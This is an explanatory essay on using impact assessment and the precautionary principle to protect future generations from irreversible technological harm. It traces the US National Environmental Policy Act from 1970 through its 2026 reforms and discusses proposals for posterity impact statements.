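# Impact assessment as a way to protect future generations from irreversible harm by technology

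## Impact assessment, precaution and irreversible harm

Impact assessment is the study of a proposed action's likely effects before anyone commits to the action. Governments require it for mines, motorways and dams, and more recently for some uses of artificial intelligence. Most of the effects it deals with appear within a few years and close to the site, and mistakes there can usually be repaired. But some technologies have effits that outlast everyone who approved them, and a few of those effects are permanent. Future generations will live with these effects but cannot vote or attend hearings now. Whether an assessment made today can protect them depends on who speaks for them, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether the findings can change or stop the decision.

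### One project, stage by stage

The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the field's professional body, published *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* in 1999. It defines environmental impact assessment as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating the effects of a development proposal before anyone takes a major decision or makes a commitment.

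In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build a solvent plant beside a river, run it for thirty years, and bury the waste on site in a pit lined with clay and plastic. Nobody knows yet that the liner will fail after about a hundred years and that the waste will reach the groundwater a hundred years after that.

At screening, officials decide whether the project needs an assessment and how detailed it should be. They often work from a list of project types and sizes. The plant is big enough to be on the list, but a small pit might not be, even if its contents are very long-lived.

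The next step is scoping, in which officials and consultants decide which effects the study will cover and write its terms of reference. The leak is most likely to be left out at this stage. If the terms set a study period of forty years (thirty of operation, ten of closure), a leak in year 200 falls outside the study. Effects left out during scoping are not forecast or monitored later. IAIA's principles do not specify a time horizon, so whoever writes the terms chooses it. Under the same principles, assessors should work within the available time, information and resources and concentrate on significant effects. This advice is sensible, but it encourages a short study period.

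The consultants then describe the baseline, the state of the site without the project. If nobody drinks the groundwater today, the baseline records an aquifer without users, and damage to it looks minor. Predictions of long-term harm are also hard to test. Engineers can check a model of dust or traffic against a similar existing plant, but nobody has observed a plastic liner for two centuries. If the assessment mentions a leak at all, it will probably note it as an uncertainty rather than quantify it.

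Next the assessors judge significance, which for IAIA means how important and how acceptable the remaining effects are. Unlike neighbours bothered by the smell, the people who would drink the water in year 200 cannot object. Building the plant may also change who is born, so that the people it seems to harm would not have existed without it, a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem.

The assessors also compare alternatives, such as another site, an incinerator, a different solvent or no plant. (The order of the stages varies, and IAIA lists this one earlier.) Burial may well look best, because its harm would come after the period under study. The next stage is mitigation, which might include a thicker liner and a fund for repairs. The fund helps only if somebody still manages it when the liner fails. The authority then decides whether to approve the project, refuse it or attach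 conditions.

Monitoring comes next. IAIA's *Impact assessment follow-up principles* call for follow-up throughout a project's life cycle. The plant's life cycle ends with its demolition, but the waste has no end date and will outlast the budgets for inspecting it.

### What makes a harm irreversible

Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo, or that would be too expensive or take too long to undo realistically. A usable definition has to be this narrow, because time runs one way and so every loss is irreversible in some sense. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never get that afternoon's work back. Having a wisdom tooth removed is also irreversible, but it doesn't call for a special protective principle.

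Death and extinction are physically final, but people can often restore a cleared forest or a polluted aquifer with enough money and time, so the irreversibility of that damage is a matter of degree. Scientists often do not specify which kind of irreversibility they mean. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) identified 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive role, and about three-quarters of them gave no definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines a change in its latest glossary as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest.

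Under that definition, a longer view brings more distant harm into an assessment but also makes more of that harm count as reversible. Glaciers, for example, come back over geological time. Buhr and colleagues point out that calling such a change reversible can amount to treating the species that die out in the meantime as dispensable. The same applies to the people who live in the centuries between the damage and the recovery, so an assessor who calls a harm reversible ought to state when it would be reversed and who would benefit.

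A loss can also be irreversible in the sense that the lost thing has no substitute. If engineers replaced a wild river with an artificial channel carrying the same water, many people would say that the river was still gone. Sunstein draws this conception of irreversibility from environmental ethics. His other conception, from environmental economics, concerns lost flexibility, since an irreversible step closes off choices that people may later want. He says that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable, because people pay limited sums to protect beaches and take limited precautions even for their children. He also concedes that the ethical conception is hard to put into practice. An assessor who follows it should describe what would be lost and not only its value in money, but has no rule for how much to spend on preventing the loss.

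The first conception does lead to a rule, but it starts from prudence, which concerns one's own future. Kai Spiekermann's chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) separates prudence from duties to later generations, which he thinks may well exist but are harder to spell out.

### The precautionary principle

Assessments of new technology often end with suggestive but incomplete evidence of harm. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos while its link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time the proof came it was often too late. The precautionary principle is a response to such cases. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use gaps in the science to justify delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment. The principle does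 not require any particular action, and a government can still decline measures it finds too expensive.

A stronger version dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. At the solvent plant, the company would have to show that the liner holds, instead of the neighbours having to show that it leaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* holds that the proponent has to meet an agreed threshold, and that critics misread the criterion when they take it to demand absolute proof of safety, which would stop nearly everything. Putting the burden on the proponent also gives firms a reason to study their products, which they have a reason to avoid when a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise.

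The German philosopher Hans Jonas had gone further in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), arguing that when forecasts of a technology's long-run effects conflict and the stakes are high enough, the bad forecast should take priority over the good one. He called this a heuristic of fear. One of his reasons was that evolution moves in small steps that allow for many errors, whereas modern technology takes large steps quickly, so correction may come too late. He also argued on moral grounds that people may gamble with what is theirs, but nobody may stake the existence of humankind for improvements it could do without.

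Harris and Holm objected in 2002 to rules of this kind for weighing evidence. They argued that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts people's beliefs, which may do more harm than good in the long run. The usual reply is that regulation differs from ordinary science. Scientists want above all to keep false claims out of the body of knowledge, but a regulator who wrongly approves a poison does more damage than one who wrongly holds back a harmless substance. Toxicologists already allow for this when they set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. They can use this factor without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, because it is a rule for acting while knowledge is missing. Jonas's advice is easier to defend as a rule of this sort than as advice about what to believe.

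In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts versions of the precautionary principle like Rio's as sensible, but objects to the strong versions because precautions carry risks too. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which have irreversible dangers of their own. Closing a logging road to protect a forest may leave diseased trees standing and let the infection spread. A principle that forbids every step with a serious risk forbids both the hazard and the precaution against it, so it gives no guidance.

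One reply is to keep the principle for the worst cases. Sunstein himself takes this line in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he proposes one principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, also writing in 2006, would have people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under four conditions:

- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
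- the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject could end in something unacceptable;
- the threat is realistic.

Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which a version of the precautionary principle fails if it recommends a precaution that it would also forbid.

These limits work well for the solvent plant, where almost all the danger is on one side and caution mostly costs money. They are less useful for choosing between coal and nuclear power. Sunstein acknowledges that there are often irreversible losses on both sides, including unrecoverable spending on precautions, and that the decision then depends on how large and how likely each loss is. So applying even the narrow principle requires a forecast at least good enough to show that the catastrophe is on one side only.

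### The value of waiting

Economists reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers whether to log a virgin redwood forest when nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, considers a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Both papers show that planners who replace an uncertain future with a single best estimate will take irreversible steps too readily, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. Such planners leave out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

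Suppose a technology yields 10 if it proves safe and −30 if it proves harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. The expected value of acting now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. An analyst who compares this with never acting, which is worth 0, would approve the technology.

Now allow a third choice. Waiting a year reveals whether the technology is safe, and a year's delay costs 1 in lost benefit. If the technology is safe, society goes ahead and gets 9. If it is harmful, society drops it and gets 0. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, which is 5.2 more than acting now. That difference is the option value, or what OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls by the name in its title. (The 1 is a real cost only if the technology is safe, because delaying a harmful one loses nothing. If the study itself cost 1 whatever it found, waiting would be worth 7.)

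The result depends on the harm being permanent. If people could clean up most of the damage afterwards, leaving a loss of 2, acting now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than waiting is worth. The two choices are worth the same when the remaining loss is 4.

Waiting is better than acting at once whenever *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *L* is the loss from that harm and *c* is the loss from delay. If *L* is 30 and *c* is 1, for example, acting at once is right only if the chance of harm is below about 3%. This rule matches the one for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), which is to invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

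Careless scoping can lead to the wrong recommendation. If the study period is so short that an assessor counts less than 4 of the 30, the break-even figure, the assessor will recommend going ahead at once. A discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analysis reduces the value of future costs and benefits, can have the same effect when the harm is a century away.

As Arrow and Fisher said, irreversibility lowers a project's net benefit, but the project may still be worth doing. Option value is also not always large. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Few estimates of this kind exist, so the 5.2 above illustrates a mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect usually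 is.

People alive now bear the cost of waiting, while the choice it keeps open passes to people who will probably be richer. The economist Thomas Schelling saw no sense in making the present generation pay for the problems of wealthier successors. His argument has some force where money can repair the damage, but much less where it can't, as when a species goes extinct.

### When only use can teach

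The example assumed that a year of waiting reveals the truth, but with new technology it often does not. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

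If waiting a year yields no new information, it is worse than acting at once in the example. The chance of harm is still 20%, so going ahead after the year is worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, against 2 for acting at once. But even a weak study can make waiting the better choice. If the study never classifies a safe technology as harmful and detects a harmful one only one time in seven, waiting is worth slightly more than acting at once, because each detection avoids a loss of 30.

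Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. They accept that the second kind strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, cannot learn what lies under the seabed without drilling exploratory wells. But they think such cases are atypical, because the main uncertainty is usually about environmental damage or the value of what would be lost, and scientists can study those without building anything. A biologist can test a forest's plants for medicines while the forest still stands. This argument is persuasive for forests but less so for a technology with no close precedent, since there may be nothing to study until someone builds it.

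Even then, the technology need not be developed at full scale. In the example, a trial at a tenth of full scale would put 3 at risk instead of 30. If it showed within the year whether the technology was harmful, it would be worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 3 = 6.6, even if the trial itself earned nothing. This works only if the harm stays in proportion to the trial and appears before the trial ends. A self-spreading organism would not meet the first condition, and the solvent plant's harm would not appear in a trial shorter than two centuries.

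Collingridge advised preferring technologies that stay easy to correct. *Reversible experiments*, a paper on nuclear energy as a social experiment, turns that idea into two conditions: people must be able to stop the technology's further development and spread, and to undo its bad consequences. *Is this technology or can it be thrown away?* (2021) proposes reversibility as a criterion in technology assessment. This test is useful to assessors because it requires less forecasting. The consultants at the solvent plant cannot say whether the liner will fail in year 100, but when they compare alternatives they can say how hard it would be to get the waste back out. Drums in a warehouse would be easier to retrieve than waste in a sealed pit, but later generations would have to pay for guards and repairs.

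## The US National Environmental Policy Act, 1970 to 2026

The procedure that the imaginary solvent plant went through comes from a real American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Many other countries have copied its main device, the environmental impact statement. A federal agency has to write one before it takes any major action that would significantly affect the human environment. Issuing a permit can count as an action, so the Act can apply to private mines and pipelines as well as public dams. It does not apply to a technology that a company develops with its own money and without needing federal approval.

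Agencies make most decisions without a full impact statement. They keep lists of routine actions, called categorical exclusions, that they have judged harmless as a class. For other actions, they often begin with a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if they find no significant effect. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were impact statements. A full statement describes the expected effects and compares alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency then publishes its decision.

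### Trustees and inventories

The Act's declaration of policy calls each generation "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". In private law, beneficiaries can sue a trustee who squanders the estate, and a court can appoint someone to represent beneficiaries who are not yet born. The Act, however, appoints no such representative, and courts have treated the declaration as a goal rather than an enforceable duty.

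The other passage imposes an actual duty, requiring every impact statement to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve. In practice agencies usually just list these resources, though they could read the requirement as an instruction to work out which choices the project would take away from later generations.

NASA's 2006 statement for the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that carried the rover Curiosity, is typical. Its section on irreversible commitments listed the energy and propellant needed to build and launch the spacecraft, the metals in it, from steel and aluminium to small amounts of silver and gold, and the plutonium that powered the rover. The list was accurate, but the loss of some steel matters to hardly anyone. Contamination of land after a launch accident might matter for a long time, but the statement covered it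 elsewhere, along with estimates of what an accident might release and whom it might harm.

At the solvent plant, the same habit would produce a list of clay, plastic and diesel fuel. The list might omit the aquifer, because the project does not consume it as it consumes those materials.

### Breeder reactors and engineered bacteria

In the Act's first fifteen years, the federal appeals court in Washington twice had to decide what the Act required for a technology that hardly existed yet.

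A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected commercial breeders by the mid-1980s and was spending more than $100 million a year on developing them. It agreed to write environmental impact statements for individual facilities but refused to write one for the whole programme, arguing that the effects of a future industry were too speculative. A group of scientists sued, and in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. AEC* (1973) the court ruled for them.

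Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion dealt with the problem that Collingridge would describe seven years later. A statement has to come late enough to contain meaningful information, and early enough for that information to affect the decision. If the AEC waited until utilities were ordering breeders, the money already spent would have settled the matter. To decide when research has gone far enough to need a statement, the court asked four questions:

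- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much meaningful information already exists about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs?
- How far is the programme making irretrievable commitments and closing off options as it goes along?
- How severe would the environmental effects be if the technology succeeded?

The breeder programme met the test. The court's question about closing off options is close to the economists' idea of option value, and the court asked it a year before Arrow, Fisher and Henry published their papers.

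The court also rejected the AEC's argument that future effects were too speculative to discuss. Wright wrote that "reasonable forecasting and speculation" was implicit in the Act, and that an agency could not escape its duty by calling every discussion of future effects a "crystal ball inquiry". The AEC had already published cost-benefit studies projecting the growth of breeder power decades ahead, so it could also say something about the waste that breeders would produce. Wright expected the agency to set out what it knew and how uncertain it was, but not to foresee the unforeseeable.

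The AEC and its successor wrote an environmental impact statement for the whole programme in the mid-1970s. Congress stopped funding the main demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983. The usual explanations are the plant's cost, cheap uranium and fear that it would spread weapons material, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed to the decision.

*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) concerned a much smaller project. Frost damages crops partly because a common bacterium on their leaves carries a protein that starts ice crystals. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, plant pathologists at Berkeley, removed the gene for the protein and proposed to spray the altered bacteria on a plot in northern California, where they might displace the natural kind. The experiment would have been among the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism outdoors.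 The National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved it in 1983 without writing an impact statement or the shorter assessment, and the foundation, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued.

The appeals court upheld an order stopping the experiment because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread. NIH had done little more than assert that few would travel and that those few would probably die. The judges thought this far too little analysis for an organism that nobody could recover once it was released, though they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. They also lifted a wider ban on NIH approving other releases, and for the moment left NIH to decide whether the whole field needed a programme statement.

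Researchers finally sprayed the bacteria in 1987, after further reviews, and reported no harm. So the court had held up a harmless experiment, as far as anyone can tell. That does not make the order a mistake. A delay of this sort costs the benefit of somewhat earlier frost protection, and the possible loss was permanent, which is the situation in which waiting is worth most. What the lawsuit bought was a proper look before the first release. (Opponents of particle colliders later tried to get the same thing from the same Act.)

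### A duty to look

NIH could have met the court's objection by writing a better assessment and then approving the same experiment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court wrote that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law professor Robert Glicksman told a House committee in 2025 that agencies are "free to ignore" the document they have prepared, according to KUNM's *Environmental review bill would sharply restrict public challenges to federal projects* (2025).

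An official could therefore publish a statement predicting that the solvent plant's liner will fail and poison the groundwater in year 200, explain that the jobs are worth it, and approve the pit. No court could block the approval under NEPA. Agencies also have considerable freedom in what they assume. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume, when licensing reactors, that buried waste would never release any radiation. The Court found it sufficient that the regulators had disclosed the uncertainty of this assumption.

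The procedure had force because a court could cancel the approval of a badly assessed project (lawyers call this vacatur) or forbid construction until the agency had done the assessment properly. This could delay a developer by years, so agencies and developers had a reason to take objections seriously in advance, even objections they were legally free to override.

### Better projects, or more paper

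Defenders of the Act say this pressure improves projects. Deron Lovaas of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in Grist's *Congress whittles away at the National Environmental Policy Act* that thorough reviews have improved designs and saved developers money. Impact statements don't record part of this effect, because agencies often change a project until its effects are too small to require a statement.

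Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is the defenders' best example. In the late 1990s, outside commenters pointed out that the Department of Energy's draft environmental impact statement on the laboratory's future neglected wildfire. The department added an analysis, and crews cleared trees around vulnerable buildings, including stores of radioactive waste. In May 2000 a fire burned thousands of acres of laboratory land, but the stored waste did not burn. Wildfire, though, was a near-term hazard that the region already knew well. No similar example shows that the Act has protected anyone from a harm two centuries away.

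Critics of the Act object mainly to the time reviews take and the length of the documents. *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, cites a study in which environmental reviews often came to nearly 600 pages and took nearly five years. Impact statements for highways were longer and slower, averaging 742 pages and 7.37 years, according to a 2020 government report described in Reuters' *U.S. infrastructure deal threatens to undercut key environmental law*. Burnside, in *Viewpoint*, recalls starting in the Forest Service in 1979, when the review of an oil well in an existing field might be a checklist. By 2000, the review of a mine could need several volumes and filing cabinets of supporting documents, and some reviews took so long that the conditions they described had changed.

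The delays have clearly shrunk since. The median statement took 2.2 years in 2024, 28% less than in 2020, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues, 2026), a letter to Congress that opposes further cuts. Medians are not strictly comparable with averages, which a few very slow projects can raise.

Litigation figures also depend on what one counts. In a 2024 memo supporting reform, the House Committee on Natural Resources put the average length of a lawsuit over an impact statement at 4.2 years. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race found that plaintiffs challenged only about one in 450 decisions under the Act. Both figures can be right. Lawsuits are rare overall but concentrated on large projects, and an agency that fears one will pad every statement to be safe. The padding protects the agency from accusations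 of omission but doesn't help future generations, because a reader looking for the one serious long-term risk has to find it among hundreds of pages on noise and traffic. Auditors who checked old statements often found the predictions too vague to test.

Slow reviews delay wind farms as well as coal mines, and people born later stand to benefit from the wind farms. Critics of the Act can cite how many years reviews take and how many pages they fill. There is no comparable figure for the harm that reviews have prevented, and a few success stories can't substitute for one.

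### Narrowing the duty, 2023 to early 2026

Congress made its first substantial amendments to the Act in 2023, in a law to raise the government's debt ceiling. The amendments limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, and gave agencies two years to complete them. Appendices do not count towards the page limit, so agencies move much of the material there. The amendments also require a statement to cover an effect only if it is reasonably foreseeable.

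A smaller, less noticed change limited the duty to report irreversible commitments of resources to *Federal* resources. An aquifer under private land is not obviously a federal resource. An agency would still have to report foreseeable pollution of the aquifer as an effect, but on a literal reading it would no longer have to report its loss as an irreversible commitment of resources.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had found the project's environmental impact statement, which ran to some 3,600 pages, inadequate because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would bring about. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Mondaq's *How Much Deference To Agency NEPA Decisions After Seven County?* quotes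 a passage in which Justice Kavanaugh wrote that intrusive judges had led nervous agencies to write ever longer statements, and that the law's goal was "to inform agency decisionmaking, not to paralyze it". The decision required courts to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth.

The ruling distinguishes two kinds of distant effect. Harm that the project itself causes later or further away, such as runoff that kills fish far downstream, may still belong in the statement. Separate projects that others may build as a result can be left out. The solvent plant's leak is of the first kind, because the escaping waste is the plant's own. The effects of a new technology may be of the second kind. The breeder programme belonged to the government, so the whole programme was the action under review, and *Seven County* did not overturn that decision. But if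 private companies had been building breeders one at a time, the agency licensing the first could now argue that it did not have to consider the next hundred.

Courts do not always defer to agencies. In a later case described on Mondaq, a district court struck down a Forest Service plan because the agency had assessed the plan's effects without working out where the temporary roads would go. The decision is unlikely to survive an appeal, according to the commentary.

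From 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, issued regulations on how every federal agency must apply the Act. In November 2024 an appeals court said that the Council had never had the power to bind other agencies. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024) criticised this conclusion as contrary to what Congress and the courts had long accepted. The Council withdrew the regulations in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures.

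Two of the lost rules matter a great deal for slow or catastrophic harm. The first originally required agencies to analyse the worst case when information was missing. A 1986 revision replaced this with a requirement to consider catastrophic effects of low probability, provided that credible science supported the analysis. This was the closest American environmental law came to a general rule for unlikely disasters, and whether such a rule still applies now varies by agency.

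The 1978 regulations also covered cumulative effects, meaning harm from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved an expansion of a gas pipeline system in Pennsylvania and Ohio in June 2026, it decided that NEPA does not require a separate analysis of these effects, according to National Law Review's *FERC to Limit Cumulative Effects Analyses*. The commission would still consider nearby activity where that helps to explain the project's own effects. If fifty small waste pits sit over one aquifer, reviewing each pit separately could miss their combined effect.

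### The law of December 2026

The largest change came with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, with a minority of Democrats in favour (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026).

The law writes into NEPA what the courts had already held, that the Act prescribes a procedure and no particular result. According to National Law Review, it describes that procedure as considering the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of federal actions. Agencies therefore don't have to consider purely speculative effects. The phrase sets no time limit, so it will mostly be up to the lead agency to decide whether a leak in year 200 is foreseeable. Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026) notes that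 lead agencies gain a larger role in defining the foreseeable effects, and that judges must defer substantially to them on what a statement covers. An agency that leaves out the leak as too uncertain is unlikely to lose in court. In 1973, by contrast, judges told the AEC to proceed with its forecasting.

Several other provisions narrow what an assessment can find. Apart from doing nothing, the agency considers only alternatives that meet the project sponsor's goals. If the company's goal is to bury waste on site, the comparison may no longer include the incinerator. Agencies may rely on an existing programme-wide review for ten years instead of five (Foley & Lardner, *Congress Passes BAAJA*, 2026), which is a long time for a technology that is changing quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) notes that the law does not restore the old requirement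 to invite public comment on a draft statement. The public may comment when the agency is deciding what to study, but at Los Alamos readers discovered what was missing by reading the draft.

The remedies have changed even more. A court that finds an agency broke NEPA sends the matter back to the agency, generally with no more than 180 days to correct the error. Meanwhile, the approval stays in force and construction can continue. A court can still halt a project with a preliminary injunction, but only if the project probably violates another federal law and the usual conditions, such as irreparable harm, are met. Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) considers the end of vacatur (the cancelling of an approval by a court) a greater loss for challengers than the limit on injunctions, because courts rarely issued injunctions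 on NEPA grounds alone. It expects challengers to turn to the Endangered Species Act and public-lands law, where these limits do not apply.

Even before the new rules, winning in court did not always stop a project. Reuters notes that the Dakota Access oil pipeline was allowed to keep running after a federal court cancelled a permit and ordered a new review. In the case of the engineered bacteria, however, the injunction mattered because it stopped the release. Under the new rules, a court that found the same fault could probably have ordered NIH to write a proper assessment within 180 days while the researchers went ahead with spraying. A corrected assessment may still be useful after a project has begun if the harm can be cleaned up. But if the organism had turned out to be dangerous and able to spread, an assessment completed after the release had begun would have come too late to undo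 the harm.

Access to the courts is narrower too. Challengers have 150 days to sue, where they once had up to six years. If the agency invited comments, they must have raised the issue in detail during the comment period. They must also allege an "actual or imminent" injury that amounts to direct harm. Someone who will drink the water in year 200 has no imminent injury, and neither does anyone alive now who objects on that person's behalf. A present-day neighbour with a complaint about dust or traffic may get into court, and future people depend on such a neighbour to sue.

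### When the harm turns up late

The new law also restricts what the government can do after it has said yes. Once a project with a non-federal sponsor has all its federal permits, agencies may not revoke them, materially alter them or otherwise interfere with construction or normal operation. This covers permits in force on or issued after 6 November 2026. National Law Review lists six exceptions:

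- a court order;
- a material breach of the permit or violation of the law;
- fraud, concealment or misrepresentation in obtaining the permit;
- a need to prevent "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate harm or damage", shown by information that the original review did not consider;
- a request from the permit holder;
- action under any applicable law or regulation.

The agency has to prove that an exception applies. If it fails, the permit is reinstated and the government pays legal and delay-related costs. If the sponsor shows that the agency acted in bad faith, the government also pays 25% to 50% of what the sponsor has spent on development and construction.

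Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* traces the provision to offshore wind projects whose permits the government had recently withdrawn after approving them. An investor who fears that the next president will cancel a permit has good reason to wait, by the same logic that Bernanke applied to business investment. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic supporter known for his work on climate change, said in a press statement quoted by Mother Jones that the law would cut emissions by gigatons. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, emphasised pipelines and an end to "frivolous litigation".

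Camacho and colleagues call the protected approvals "Forever Permits". They argue that the law allows near-term and often irreversible damage in exchange for distant and uncertain climate benefits. They add that even the most favourable modelling includes a scenario in which emissions stay roughly the same, and that it leaves out emissions from additional exports of liquefied gas. Both sides appeal to the interests of later generations, and which side is right depends largely on what gets built. The law protects a gas plant's permit as firmly as a wind farm's, which is a weakness if the aim is to protect the future, because the two differ in how much lasting damage they could do.

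The word "immediate" is the biggest obstacle to acting on harm discovered late. Suppose that in the solvent plant's tenth year, laboratory tests show that the liner ages faster than anyone thought and will fail in forty years. The agency wants to stop the company from burying more waste. The information is new and the harm is specific and substantial, but a leak forty years away is hard to call immediate or urgent. By the time the leak is close enough to fit those words, the pit will be full. The Wingspread conference wanted the proponent of an activity to carry the burden of proof. Here the agency that wants to take a precaution carries it, and also risks a large bill if it loses.

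The agency might still qualify for the last exception if a pollution statute gives it power to act. The scope of that exception is unclear. Beveridge & Diamond read it as exempting whatever existing law authorises, while Hunton describes it as a change in law and calls the exceptions very limited. The broadest reading would leave little of the ban, since agencies nearly always act under some law. Judges tend to avoid readings that make a provision pointless, so they may choose a narrower one, but no court has ruled on it yet.

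An agency could prepare for this when it first grants the permit, but only for dangers that someone has foreseen by then. The permit could require regular tests of the liner, and require burial to stop if the plastic falls below a stated strength. A company that continued burial would then be in breach, and a material breach is grounds for revocation even if the harm is not immediate.

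## Posterity impact statements: proposals for assessing effects on future people

A NEPA review covers environmental effects, so it would miss most of the burden that governments can place on later generations through debts, weapons or a constitution that nobody can amend. A posterity impact statement would be an official account of how a law or policy of any kind would affect future generations. Its advocates disagree about what it should measure and what should happen after a bad result.

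### Protecting the power to decide

In *Representing future generations* (2010), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson proposes a body of trustees, either experts or randomly chosen citizens, who would stand outside the legislature and protect the democratic process for future citizens. He expects democracies to neglect future generations because elected officials want results before their terms end and answer to voters who are alive now.

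Thompson suggests that the trustees could require a government to justify in writing any harm its actions might do to the democratic capacities of future citizens, meaning their ability to make informed decisions together and to control their government. The government would have to show that the action was necessary to carry out the will of present citizens, and that no less restrictive alternative was available at reasonable cost. It would then defend the statement before an independent authority, perhaps the trustees themselves. Thompson expects the main benefit to come earlier, when officials draft the policy knowing they will face these questions. The trustees could also temporarily suspend an action, but a court would review their challenge. Thompson offers all of this as speculation.

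Thompson protects capacities because nobody can predict the preferences of future people. People three centuries from now may not want national parks or need renewable fuels. Thompson grants that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease, but they should decide how to deal with such harms and what to give up to do so. The less anyone knows about their wishes, the stronger the case for leaving them a working way to decide. His minimum standard adapts John Locke's rule that people who take land from the common stock must leave "enough and as good" for others.

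A government that wanted to install permanent surveillance of opposition parties would have to write one of Thompson's statements. The owners of the solvent plant, or the officials who license it, probably would not, because people with a poisoned aquifer can still vote. Caney points out in *Political Institutions for the Future* that the proposal leaves out civil rights and social, economic and environmental justice. This narrow scope avoids difficult forecasts, but it excludes too much. Thompson cites irreversible environmental damage as a reason to worry about future generations, but his statement would cover such damage only where it was bad enough to weaken political institutions.

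### John and MacAskill's version

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose a posterity impact statement for every bill with significant effects beyond the usual policy window of two to four years. The statement would assess effects on future people's welfare in general. As longtermists, they hold that improving the very long-run future matters enormously because most of the people present actions can affect have not been born.

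Somebody has to decide which effects are significant, and a bill's sponsors have a reason to find none. John and MacAskill mention other possible triggers for an impact statement: a rule that covers every proposal, a request from a minority of legislators, or a court order. The minority request looks the most useful because a bill's opponents are the most willing to search for its faults, though they are also the most eager to delay it.

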